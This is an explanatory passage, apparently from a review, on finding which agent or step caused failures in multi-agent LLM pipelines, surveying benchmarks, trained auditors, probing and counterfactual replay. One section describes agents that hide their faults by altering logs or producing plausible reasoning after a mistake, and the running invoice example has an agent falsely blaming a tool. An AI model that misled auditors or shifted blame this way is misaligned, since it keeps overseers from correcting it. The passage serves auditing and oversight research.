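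In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined how common such problems are. With six expert annotators, they studied seven frameworks for building multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the original version attributed 41.77% of failures to specification (such as unclear prompts or badly defined roles), 36.94% to misalignment between agents (breakdowns in communication and coordination), and 21.30% to poor verification of the work.

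*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that a later version expanded the data to more than 1,600 annotated runs and renamed the first category "system design issues". In that version, Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove all of these failures, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy and gives shares of 32.3% for misalignment and 23.5% for verification, leaving 44.2% for the first category. It presents these as rates for its own runs, so they may not be comparable with the original figures.

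Agents may still be at fault for some of the more than 40% of failures in the first category. It includes agents that ignored explicit instructions or kept repeating a finished step, and an operator could reasonably blame the agent for either. Conversely, a failure to share information may count as misalignment even if the pipeline gave the agent no way to share it. The categories describe what went wrong, but to find the cause, an investigator still has to ask which change would have prevented the failure. More than one change might have prevented it, which is why *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for a single failure.

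## How well can a model find the culprit by reading the log?

Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, was the first benchmark for finding the culprit from a log. It contains logs of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In 126 of the runs, a program had assembled the team of agents, and these logs average about 9 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a team that engineers designed by hand, and their logs average about 29 steps.

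Three experts labelled the decisive error in each run and the agent responsible for it. They initially disagreed on some of the labels they were unsure about, and settled them by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for a model to read a log:

- It reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step.
- It reads the log one step at a time and stops when it decides that the decisive mistake has occurred.
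- It uses binary search, choosing the half of the log that contains the mistake, then the half of that half, until one step remains.

Reading step by step fails if the auditor raises a false alarm before it reaches the real mistake. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless steps, and its errors were independent, it would get past 19 such steps only 38% of the time. Binary search can fail by discarding the half of the log that contains the mistake. An auditor that chose the correct half 90% of the time would find the mistake among 32 steps in 59% of logs, because it would have to choose correctly five times in a row.

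As the auditor, GPT-4o identified the agent at fault most accurately when it read the whole log, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. It identified the exact step most accurately when it read the log step by step, but succeeded only 14.2% of the time. The step is harder to find because an agent usually acts several times, so an auditor can name the right agent but the wrong step. In 2026, Liao and colleagues also found that every method they compared on Who&When was less accurate at finding the step than the agent.

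### What agents' inputs add to their outputs

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it had received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the benchmark's failures, a developer could not reliably find where the failure began from the outputs alone. In April 2026, they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. Software between the agents and the model provider recorded each request and response, including the instructions and earlier messages that an agent could see. TraceElephant's logs also include metadata, such as the agents' roles and the design of the system.

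Chen and colleagues measured how much this information helps by removing parts of it. The auditor was an agent that could search the log and knew the correct answer to the original task.

| Contents of the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

In the invoice example, a log that records outputs but not inputs shows that the checker approved the payment, but not whether it had received the purchase order. An auditor could not tell whether the checker was careless or never had the order.

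Operators often don't know the correct answer to a task, which is why they use the pipeline. Without that answer, the same auditor found the responsible agent in 59.1% of runs and the faulty step in 26.1%.

The ranking of the reading methods also changed. When the auditor had the full logs and the correct answer, it found the step in 28.1% of runs by reading everything at once, compared with 16.7% by reading step by step and 12.9% by binary search. Chen and colleagues suggest that reading step by step did worse because their logs were longer, so the auditor had too much text to process by the later steps.

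### Results in late 2026

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o did. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for five commercial models on part of Who&When. Judging by the percentages, the study used 63 logs from the automatically assembled teams and 28 from Magentic-One.

| Model | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
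|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The Magentic-One sample is so small that the two Opus models' step accuracy differs by a single log. Still, the best model missed the exact step in nearly half of the short logs and about three-fifths of the long ones.

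Two models reading the same log will often blame different steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared models as auditors on 57 runs, 47 of which had failed. Three models from different families gave the same answer in only 3 runs. The two most similar models, GPT-5.5 and o3, marked the same step in 21.

### Training an auditor on labelled failures

General-purpose models have had little training on this task, so several groups have trained specialised auditor models. This requires far more labelled failures than experts can supply by hand. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automatically generated a set of more than 2,000, called TracerTraj. To label failed runs, they had a model given the right answer correct one step at a time until the rerun succeeded. They also created new failures from successful runs by using a program to corrupt a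 step and keeping the result if the run then failed.

They used these examples to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model proposed several culprits for each log and received a reward for each proposal:

reward = ½ × exp(−(guessed step − true step)² / 2) + ½ × (1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0).

An answer in the wrong format scored 0, a perfect answer scored 1, and an answer that named the right agent but was one step too early or too late scored about 0.80. This partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can find the exact step.

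On Who&When's Magentic-One logs, the trained model, without being given the correct answers, found the agent in 63.8% of runs and the step in 20.7%. The same model scored 39.5% and 3.5% before training, and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.0% and 19.0%. On the logs from automatically assembled teams, however, Claude Sonnet 4 found the step slightly more often than the trained model (38.8% to 37.3%).

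AgenTracer writes out its reasoning before naming a culprit. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, instead trained a model that calculates a probability of fault for every agent and every step. It works as follows:

1. A text encoder turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The model combines each step with its neighbours, treating earlier and later ones separately. Earlier steps help show whether a step was wrong, while later ones show what effect it had.
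3. It represents each agent by its role and its own steps, giving more weight to the most informative ones.
4. It adds the agent's representation back to each of that agent's steps, so that it can judge whether the action suited the role.

On a test set from TracerTraj, ASCon found the agent at fault in 81.0% of runs and the faulty step in 63.3%. The next-best method scored 75.2% and 52.7%, AgenTracer scored 62.7% and 22.4%, and an auditor that read the whole log at once scored 59.8% and 20.5%.

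ASCon's lead is large, but its training data came from the same collection as the test. Some failures in that collection are artificial, and a program that injects a fault can leave traces. A trained auditor may learn to recognise those traces without learning to find mistakes.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that this can happen. It examined several benchmarks, including *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs. To build *Who&When Pro*, its developers replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and injected a fault there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew where each failure began without asking experts.

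One part of the benchmark has 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, each with an injected fault. A simple classifier that scored each step using only that step's words found the fault in every run, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of them. The classifier succeeded even where finding the fault should require comparing two steps. In one such run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step noted that the book was not there.

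An even simpler clue in these runs was that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the injected fault in 310 of the 311. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the labels, and both reached at least 99.7% accuracy. They then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the fault, leaving the fault unchanged. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger model's by 31 to 36. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9; neither had trained on these labels.

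Artificial faults can also distort comparisons between auditors. On the AFTraj benchmark, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the faults. But the classifier did better on artificial faults (65.7% to 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). The type of task may explain part of this difference, because all the coding failures in the test were artificial.

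Xu and Gao did not test ASCon or AgenTracer, so it is unclear how much either relies on such clues. ASCon probably learned something more general, because it also improved other auditors' accuracy on data from outside its training collection. Operators should still test a trained auditor on natural failures from their own pipeline before using it.

### Checking each handover

An auditor can also work more systematically without special training. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, October 2026) examines how agents use the information they receive. In one example, a program correctly calculates that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeat the error. A map of who relied on whom would connect all these steps without showing where the answer went wrong.

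BLADE uses a decision model called Jev, which assigns a probability to each answer in a fixed list. Jev first estimates which earlier steps each step depended on, repeated, contradicted or repaired. BLADE then selects up to two likely sources for each step, and Jev estimates whether the agent used them faithfully, introduced an error, or passed on or repaired an existing one. Finally, Jev reads the whole log again with these findings and picks the decisive step. It can pick a step without a negative finding, since a local mistake may not have affected the outcome.

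In the invoice pipeline, this procedure should flag the reader for misreading its source and the checker for accepting a figure without verifying it. It should not flag the payer, which passed on an existing error. The last stage would then choose between the reader and the checker.

On Who&When's Magentic-One logs, BLADE found the step in 31.0% of runs, compared with 24.1% when Jev read the whole log without the findings. Binary search with Jev also scored 31.0%. Across five sets of logs, BLADE beat reading the whole log by an average of 5.6 points (95% interval 2.8 to 8.6).

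The findings themselves seem to account for only part of this gain. On the 126 logs from automatically assembled teams, they raised Jev's accuracy from 50.0% to 54.0%, or about five more logs. When the researchers shuffled the evidence so that it referred to the wrong handovers, accuracy was still 52.4%. On the Magentic-One runs from Who&When Pro, shuffling reduced accuracy to below what Jev achieved with no findings.

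BLADE's findings are also much more informative about artificial faults than about natural ones. On those Who&When Pro runs, 59.5% of the decisions BLADE flagged for introducing an error were the decisive step, compared with 9.8% of the others. On Who&When's natural failures, the figures were 11.9% and 5.2%. In ordinary failures, a flagged handover will usually not be the origin, so an operator should treat it as a place to look.

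Guo, Long and Zhang also found a leak in the Who&When Pro logs. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of its instructions, and in 636 of 811 runs the injected step was the only one that differed from its ledger entry. They removed the ledger before testing, but an auditor with access to it could have found most of the faults by comparing each step with its entry.

### Does a model know more than it answers?

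Zheng and colleagues investigated whether models miss the failing step because they cannot recognise it or because they recognise it but do not use that information. As a model reads a log, it represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers, to pick out the failing step from the activations at the end of every step.

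Zheng and colleagues tested seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For every model, the probe found the failing step more often than the model did when asked. The largest, Qwen 7B, found the step in 14.3% of the 63 test logs from automatically assembled teams when asked in the most effective way, while the probe found it in 47.6%. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

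That interpretation may be too strong. The probe was trained on labelled failures, whereas the models answered without such training. It could have learned what failing steps usually look like, much as Xu and Gao's word-based classifier did on another benchmark. The researchers could measure how much the model itself contributes by training a classifier on the same labels, using only the words of each step, and comparing it with the probe.

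A second experiment used the models' internal workings more directly. Attention heads are components that determine which earlier text a model draws on at a given moment. Just before the model answered, some of these heads tended to focus on the failing step. Zheng and colleagues used a vote among these heads to choose a step, then adjusted the heads that most influenced the answer to steer it towards that step. They call this grafting. It needs labelled logs to select the heads, but not to diagnose new failures.

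Grafting found the exact step more often than any way of asking, for all seven models on both sets of logs. Qwen 7B's step accuracy rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on the logs from automatic teams. But in three of the 14 comparisons, grafting was worse than the best way of asking at finding the agent.

An operator still gets better results by asking the best commercial model than by probing or grafting. On the same 63 logs, GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4% of the steps, compared with 47.6% for the best probe and 38.1% for the best grafted model. On the 28 Magentic-One logs, the best figures were 39.3% for asking and 28.6% for both probing and grafting. Probing and grafting also require access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. The study did not test whether a probe inside a commercial model would improve on that model's answers.

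### Typical mistakes

Auditors often name the step where a fault becomes visible. In a case from *AgenTracer*, a pipeline gave the wrong answer when asked which region had the highest sales of infant formula. At step 2, a web agent had retrieved a file with the wrong date. Qwen3-8B blamed a code error at step 6, and Claude Sonnet 4 also focused on that step, though it suspected a deeper cause. AgenTracer identified step 2, using evidence that appeared only at step 11.

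A related mistake is to blame something that looks wrong but did little harm. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors often blame an incomplete search or a formatting error that a later check could correct, and miss the mistake that decided the outcome.

Where a mistake occurs in a run affects how easily an auditor finds it. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues' auditor found 8% of the decisive mistakes in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early planning mistakes may have no visible effect until much later, while late mistakes often leave an error message or a contradiction nearby. Missing early mistakes is a serious weakness because most decisive mistakes in that system occurred early.

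An auditor can also look better than it is if errors tend to fall at the same point in the log. Xu and Gao found that always blaming the final step was right in 63.3% of video tasks on average, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1. A benchmark score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a fixed guess like this.

Long logs also make the faulty step harder to find. In Who&When Pro's Magentic-One runs, BLADE found the step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps but only 56.1% of longer ones. Accuracy fell similarly, from 74.4% to 52.6%, when the whole log was read without BLADE's findings. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a longer log contains more steps to choose from. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a filter that picks out unusual parts of a run and directs the auditor to them. Across six auditors, it improved agent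 accuracy by 11.2% and step accuracy by 7.7%.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, weaker models auditing failed software tasks were biased toward blaming the task when an agent was at fault. The best auditor could run code and tests, and its agreement with human labels was 0.833, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Software failures may be unusually easy to investigate because an auditor can check its suspicion by running a test.

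### One culprit or several?

Some apparent mistakes may be reasonable answers that differ from the label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) challenged the practice of accepting only one culprit. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

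The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of how the task should have gone. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The disagreement was probably greater because In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance on which perspective to take. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who worked from a fixed definition of the decisive step, agreed fairly well.

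In and colleagues asked each model three times to name suspect steps, then ranked the steps by how often the model named them. They compared this ranking with the experts' using a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the steps marked by the most experts are near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs, where a random ranking scored 0.13, and 0.79 on runs from automatically assembled teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31. Combining models from different companies usually improved the score slightly.

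They conclude that earlier benchmarks, rather than the models, caused the poor results. This is only partly convincing. A ranking can score well even when its first suspect is wrong, so these scores are not evidence that models find the origin reliably. Disagreement among experts also cannot explain why GPT-4.1 missed 41% of the faults in the text games, because the researchers knew which step they had changed.

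A ranked list is still more useful to an operator than a single name, because it can include both the reader and the checker. But a benchmark that accepts several culprits has to penalise false accusations. On Aegis, where the task is to name every faulty agent in a run, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of culprits counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

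### Dishonest agents and altered logs

Almost all of these benchmarks assume that the log is truthful and complete and that no agent is trying to mislead the reader. They also consist mainly of failed runs, so they seldom test whether an auditor would accuse an agent when nothing went wrong.

TraceElephant's recorder is outside the agents' control, but even a faithful log includes any false statements the agents made, such as the return numbers an agent invented in the AgentDecept benchmark.

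Chen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from every log, so the gaps did not favour any agent. But a dishonest agent or vendor would remove only the entries that point to its own fault, leaving the auditor with a log that looks detailed but points to someone else.

There is little evidence on how auditors cope with agents that hide their faults. The nearest test is POIROT's simulated trading firm, where even independent voting seldom identified the saboteur. Xu and Gao added text to logs to test what trained models had learned. An agent could mislead an auditor in the same way by continuing to produce plausible reasoning after its own mistake.

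## Does rerunning the pipeline reveal the cause?

An auditor can only infer from a log what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Counterfactual replay lets the operator test this by rerunning the recorded task with one step changed and seeing whether it still fails. *DoVer* (2025) describes a debugging method for multi-agent systems that treats an attribution as a hypothesis to be tested.

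### Restore, replace, continue

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to score how well models diagnose failures. Their agents handled refunds and recalls in a simulated online shop, and a program checked the shop's final records. The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the shop to its state just before the suspect step, by repeating every earlier action and confirming that each returns exactly the recorded result.
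2. Replace the suspect step with a different action.
3. Let the same agent continue on its own, making every later decision afresh.
4. Repeat the continuation five times and calculate the success rate.
5. Do the same with the agent's original action, and subtract that success rate from the first.

Agents sample their outputs at random, so some failed runs succeed on a second attempt without any correction. As a placebo test, Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action there, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) warns that rerunning a whole task mixes the effect of a repair with this kind of chance variation.

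In the invoice example, the operator would replace the reader's 12,500 with 1,250 and rerun the tool, the checker and the payer. The company would then pay the right amount. To test the payer's accusation, the operator would keep the reader's figure and replace the tool's output with the correct conversion of 12,500 euros. That is 13,750 dollars, which the tool had already returned, so the overpayment would recur.

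In both tests, the operator uses the payer's report only as a suggestion of which step to examine, not as evidence. The operator still has to trust the record of the earlier steps and the check used to determine whether a run failed.

### What 20 reruns can show

Suppose a task fails in 18 of 20 reruns when the operator repeats the suspect step as recorded, and in 5 of 20 when the operator corrects it. The failure rate falls from 90% to 25%, a difference of 65 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

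√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 20) ≈ 0.118.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a rough 95% interval of 42 to 88 points. Combining a Wilson interval for each rate, which suits small samples better, gives 35 to 81. Either way, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With only five reruns of each version, the same rates would give a rough interval twice as wide.

Correcting this step prevents many failures under the conditions of the rerun, but the fault may have begun elsewhere, another correction might work as well, and the agent may not have broken a duty. Something else can also go wrong, since five failures remained after the correction.

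Replay can also measure how often a model's diagnosis leads to a working repair. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the logs of 62 failed runs and asked each for one replacement action per run. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo (95% interval 40 to 63). The weakest raised it by 32.3 points more than the placebo, but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

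### Searching for the step

An investigator with no suspect can try correcting each step in turn. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on failed runs by a single agent. A language model proposed three small corrections for each step, and a step counted as responsible if at least one of them turned the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), with rates from 52.4% in school mathematics to 21.9% in difficult web searches.

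In the web-browsing tasks, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, so those repairs were not tested by real reruns. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand from each of two browsing benchmarks and confirmed about 91% on one and 86% on the other.

Accepting a single successful rerun is also risky when agents sample at random. If an uncorrected rerun had a 5% chance of succeeding, three independent tries at each of ten steps would produce at least one success by chance 79% of the time. *VERSE* (2026), which replays software tasks, counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. Under the same assumptions, that would reduce the 79% to about 7%.

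*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model make the decision again many times instead of writing a correction. It lets the rest of the task run each time and measures how often the outcome is bad. The difficulty is that resampling an early step also resamples every later one.

Suppose the reader misreads the invoice on one attempt in five and the checker never compares it with the purchase order. If the operator restarts the pipeline before the reader opens the file, 80% of reruns succeed, even though opening the file did not cause the failure. Restarting at the reading step also succeeds 80% of the time, but restarting any later never does. Shah therefore picks the point of commitment, the latest step at which a new decision still makes a significant difference. In this example, that step is the misreading.

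However, if the checker made the comparison in half of its reruns, the same rule would pick the checker. The rule finds the last chance to prevent the failure, which is not necessarily where the fault entered. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step similarly. Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known causes, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the log to estimate the effect of a correction. It multiplies each agent's Shapley value by the improvement a simulation predicts if that agent had performed normally. A second procedure ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure. On Who&When, the method found the faulty step in 36.2% of runs by automatically assembled teams and 18.2% of Magentic-One runs. These figures may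 be imprecise because the researchers set aside only a tenth of the 184 logs for testing.

A more direct test used 50 failures. GPT-4o rewrote the step that the method blamed, and the pipeline ran again from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 15.4% without a repair and 18.3% after a random change. The targeted repairs therefore did more than give the agents another attempt, but some of the gain may have come from better-written corrections rather than from choosing the right step.

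### Comparing complete runs

Another approach reruns the whole task many times and looks for actions that occur mostly in failed runs. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted this from software testing, where engineers suspect the lines of code that failing tests execute most often. They reran each task 20 times and used a language model to reduce the logs to comparable entries, each containing an agent, an action and the resulting state. The core of an entry's score is

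½ × (failed runs with the entry / all failed runs + failed runs with the entry / all runs with the entry).

Further factors adjust for how often the agent acts and how often it repeats the action.

Suppose the invoice pipeline runs 20 times. In 12 runs, the reader misreads the amount, the checker skips the comparison and the company overpays. In three, the checker catches the misreading. In the other five, the reader gets the amount right and the checker skips the comparison. The misreading scores ½ × (12/12 + 12/15) = 0.90, and the skipped comparison scores 0.85.

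But the tool's conversion to 13,750 dollars occurs in the same 15 runs as the misreading, so it also scores 0.90. A warning email that the payer sent after every overpayment would score 1.00, although it caused none of them. The core score cannot distinguish the origin of a fault from steps that carry it or react to it. A replay that changed only the email would show that the email made no difference.

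Ge and colleagues identified the right agent in 57.6% of Who&When's failures and the right action in 29.3%. On the longer Magentic-One logs, they identified the right action in 41.4% of failures, about as often as the best model that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2026 on a smaller sample. Each diagnosis took 105 minutes on average. With five reruns instead of 20, the number of actions they identified correctly fell from 54 to an average of 46.

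### Getting the same run back

A replay is informative only if it starts from the state the original run had reached. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), using 24 snapshots of an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed program, so no language model added variation.

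Five copies restored from each snapshot behaved identically, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Restoring that position removed every difference. An operator who compared the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. But the divergence never changed the final grade, so it might not have affected an attribution.

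Login details can cause similar trouble. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Using the declared settings, they reproduced the printed output, database changes and test results of 42 runs. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. When they ignored printed text, 66 runs matched under the declared settings and 70 with the resets, so most of the gap came from differences in that text.

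Reconstructions can appear to match and still behave differently. In one case, two reconstructions of the same run had the same output and database contents but different login tokens. When Liu and Lu added the same commands to both, a change to a playlist succeeded in one and failed in the other.

Language models also add variation between runs. A hosted model may answer the same prompt differently each time, even with its temperature, which controls random sampling, set to zero. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on how many requests the provider processes together. A tiny difference can change one word, which can then change the rest of the answer. Shah obtained exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

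Providers also update their models. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists the exact model version among the preconditions for replay, along with the permissions and policies in force. An operator who depends on a hosted model may have to settle for comparing failure rates. Alternating runs of the original and corrected pipelines would help ensure that an update affects both.

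Published methods seldom measure how closely their replays match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined several that rerun agents from an intermediate point, and none reported a measured rate of agreement.

### Side effects and cost

Replaying the payer's step with a live bank connection would send the money again. Shah excludes tools with real side effects and uses mock versions instead. *VERSE* runs each replay in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the software environment.

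Rerunning the pipeline with a mock tool that always works cannot reveal that the real one failed. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) also criticises replay methods that change only the agents' steps, because they cannot test for a fault in the infrastructure. When an agent blames a tool, the operator needs to be able to change the tool's output as well as the agents' actions to test the accusation.

Replaying every step takes a lot of computation. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* averaged 66 steps, so testing every step with five continuations of each version would take 660 continuations per failure. An operator can avoid most of these by having a model read the log first and replaying only the steps it flags as likely causes. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) proposes predicting what a replay would show without running it. This takes less computation but doesn't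 directly test whether a step caused the failure.

### Several mistakes at once

Rerunning the pipeline with one step corrected at a time can miss every agent at fault. Suppose two agents wrongly approve a payment, and either approval is enough to release it. Correcting one approval doesn't stop the payment, so replay finds no effect for either agent. Only a test that corrects both shows that they caused the failure together. For 5 of the 62 failures in *ReplayRCA*, no single correction from any model repaired the failure, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

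When a failure requires two mistakes together, the opposite problem arises. In one of Shah's artificial examples, each mistake recurs 30% of the time when its step is redrawn. Redrawing one step while keeping the other mistake lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step appears to account for 70 points. These effects add up to 140 points, but redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate to 9%, a total effect of 91 points. Shah's Shapley estimate divides that total almost equally, giving the steps 44 and 45 points.

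This division requires many more reruns. Exact Shapley values require the outcome for all 2^N combinations of N agents, so *MACIE* (2025) estimates them from a random sample. Testing 20 separate steps would involve more than a million combinations.

### When a repair works in the wrong place

A fair test replaces a party's output with what that party should have produced from the inputs it had. Suppose the operator instead replaces the currency tool's output with 1,375 dollars, the amount the company actually owed. The payment is now correct, but this doesn't show that the tool was at fault, because no converter could have produced that figure from 12,500 euros. The operator supplied the right answer from outside the step.

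Bonagiri and colleagues gave the model that wrote their corrections the right answer to the task and told it not to use the answer directly. Removing the answer lowered results on the difficult web searches by 21 points. If that drop is from the main repair rate of 21.9%, almost no repairs there would remain. On coding tasks, removing the answer slightly improved results. Canale and Soulis discarded or shortened free text in the replacement action so that a diagnosing model could not use it to send instructions to the agent.

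Even a fair repair may not be at the step where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could rescue the run. When they let GPT-6.1 Sol change only the final step, its repairs still beat the placebo by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when it could choose any step. Yet the final step was the models' most common choice in only 13 of the 62 runs.

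To find the origin of the error, the operator also has to check whether each step's output was correct for the inputs it received. Changing the output of either the currency tool or the reader can prevent the overpayment, but of the two, only the reader's output was wrong for its inputs.

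## What must be recorded to trace a failure to its source?

To find where a fault entered a pipeline, an operator has to compare what each step received with what it produced. To rerun a step, the operator also needs the state in which it began. These details form the provenance of a piece of data, meaning what produced it, from which inputs, and when.

### The invoice as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such histories, *PROV-DM* (2013). It describes a history as a graph with three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a figure. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a responsible party, which can be a person, a company or any running software, so an ordinary currency converter counts as one.

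Links between the nodes record that an activity "used" an entity, that an entity "was generated by" an activity, or that an activity "was associated with" a responsible party. They can also record that one party "acted on behalf of" another, in which case the party being represented keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The links point back in time, so an investigator can follow them from a result to its sources.

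In the invoice example, the graph has five activities:

| Activity | Used | Generated | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Invoice for 1,250 euros | Figure of 12,500 euros | Reader agent |
| Conversion | 12,500 euros, rate of 1.10 | 13,750 dollars | Currency tool |
| Check | 13,750 dollars | Approval | Checker agent |
| Payment | 13,750 dollars, approval | Bank transfer | Payer agent |
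| Reporting | Operator's question | Claim that the tool returned a wrong amount | Payer agent |

To test the payer's claim, the operator starts at the bank transfer and follows the links back to the 13,750 dollars, then to the conversion and its two inputs. The conversion was correct for those inputs, so the tool was not at fault. The next link back leads to the reader's mistake.

The links only show the operator which values to compare. The graph would have the same shape if the reader had read the invoice correctly, so the operator could not use a graph without the values to refute the payer's claim.

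The purchase order is also an entity, but no activity links to it, which suggests that the checker never opened it. That inference is sound only if the software recorded every input. A link would show only that the checker opened the purchase order, not that the order affected the result. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the artist used the paint but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV has a separate link, "was derived from", for cases of real influence, but it leaves open how to establish that influence.

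### What the record of one step must contain

PROV supplies a vocabulary and leaves the choice of details to its users. For failure attribution, the record of each step should contain the following:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact input | Did the step have what it needed, and was its output right for that input? |
| Model, prompt version and settings | Which configuration acted? |
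| Tool request | What did the agent ask the tool to do? |
| Raw tool response | What did the tool return, before any agent described it? |
| Output | What did the step pass on? |
| Identity | Which agent or tool acted, and for whom? |
| Start and end times | Could the step have known a given fact when it acted? |
| Parent steps | What started this step, and where did its inputs come from? |
| Random seed, where available | How closely can a rerun repeat the step? |

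The exact input is the text the model received after the surrounding software had assembled and shortened it. If the software cut the purchase order from the checker's prompt because the conversation had grown too long, a log of the files attached to the task would make it seem that the checker had overlooked it. The exact input would show that the checker never had the document. In experiments with TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues found that auditors locate the faulty step more often when logs include inputs.

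A model's name often doesn't identify which version ran, because a provider can serve different versions under one name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that responded. It also has a field for the random seed, but describes repeated results with the same seed only as "more likely". The model's seed also doesn't control randomness in the tools, which made Pakhomov and Nijkamp's replays diverge.

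Many systems also save the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which can give an investigator leads. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution that this text is model output, not an observation of how the model reached its answer. A model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored note it never mentions.

Records should include the history of each note an agent stores. An agent might save "this supplier's usual invoice is 12,500 euros" after one misreading and rely on the note a month later. The misreading would not appear in the later run. Wang and colleagues recommend recording where each item in an agent's memory came from, when the agent wrote it, how it has changed and which later steps used it.

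### Distributed tracing

Software engineers already have a method for connecting the records of many separate programs. Google developed an influential version to find out why services such as web search were slow. One search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who noticed a delay might not know which services had taken part. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, describe how the system works:

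1. Each incoming request gets a trace identifier.
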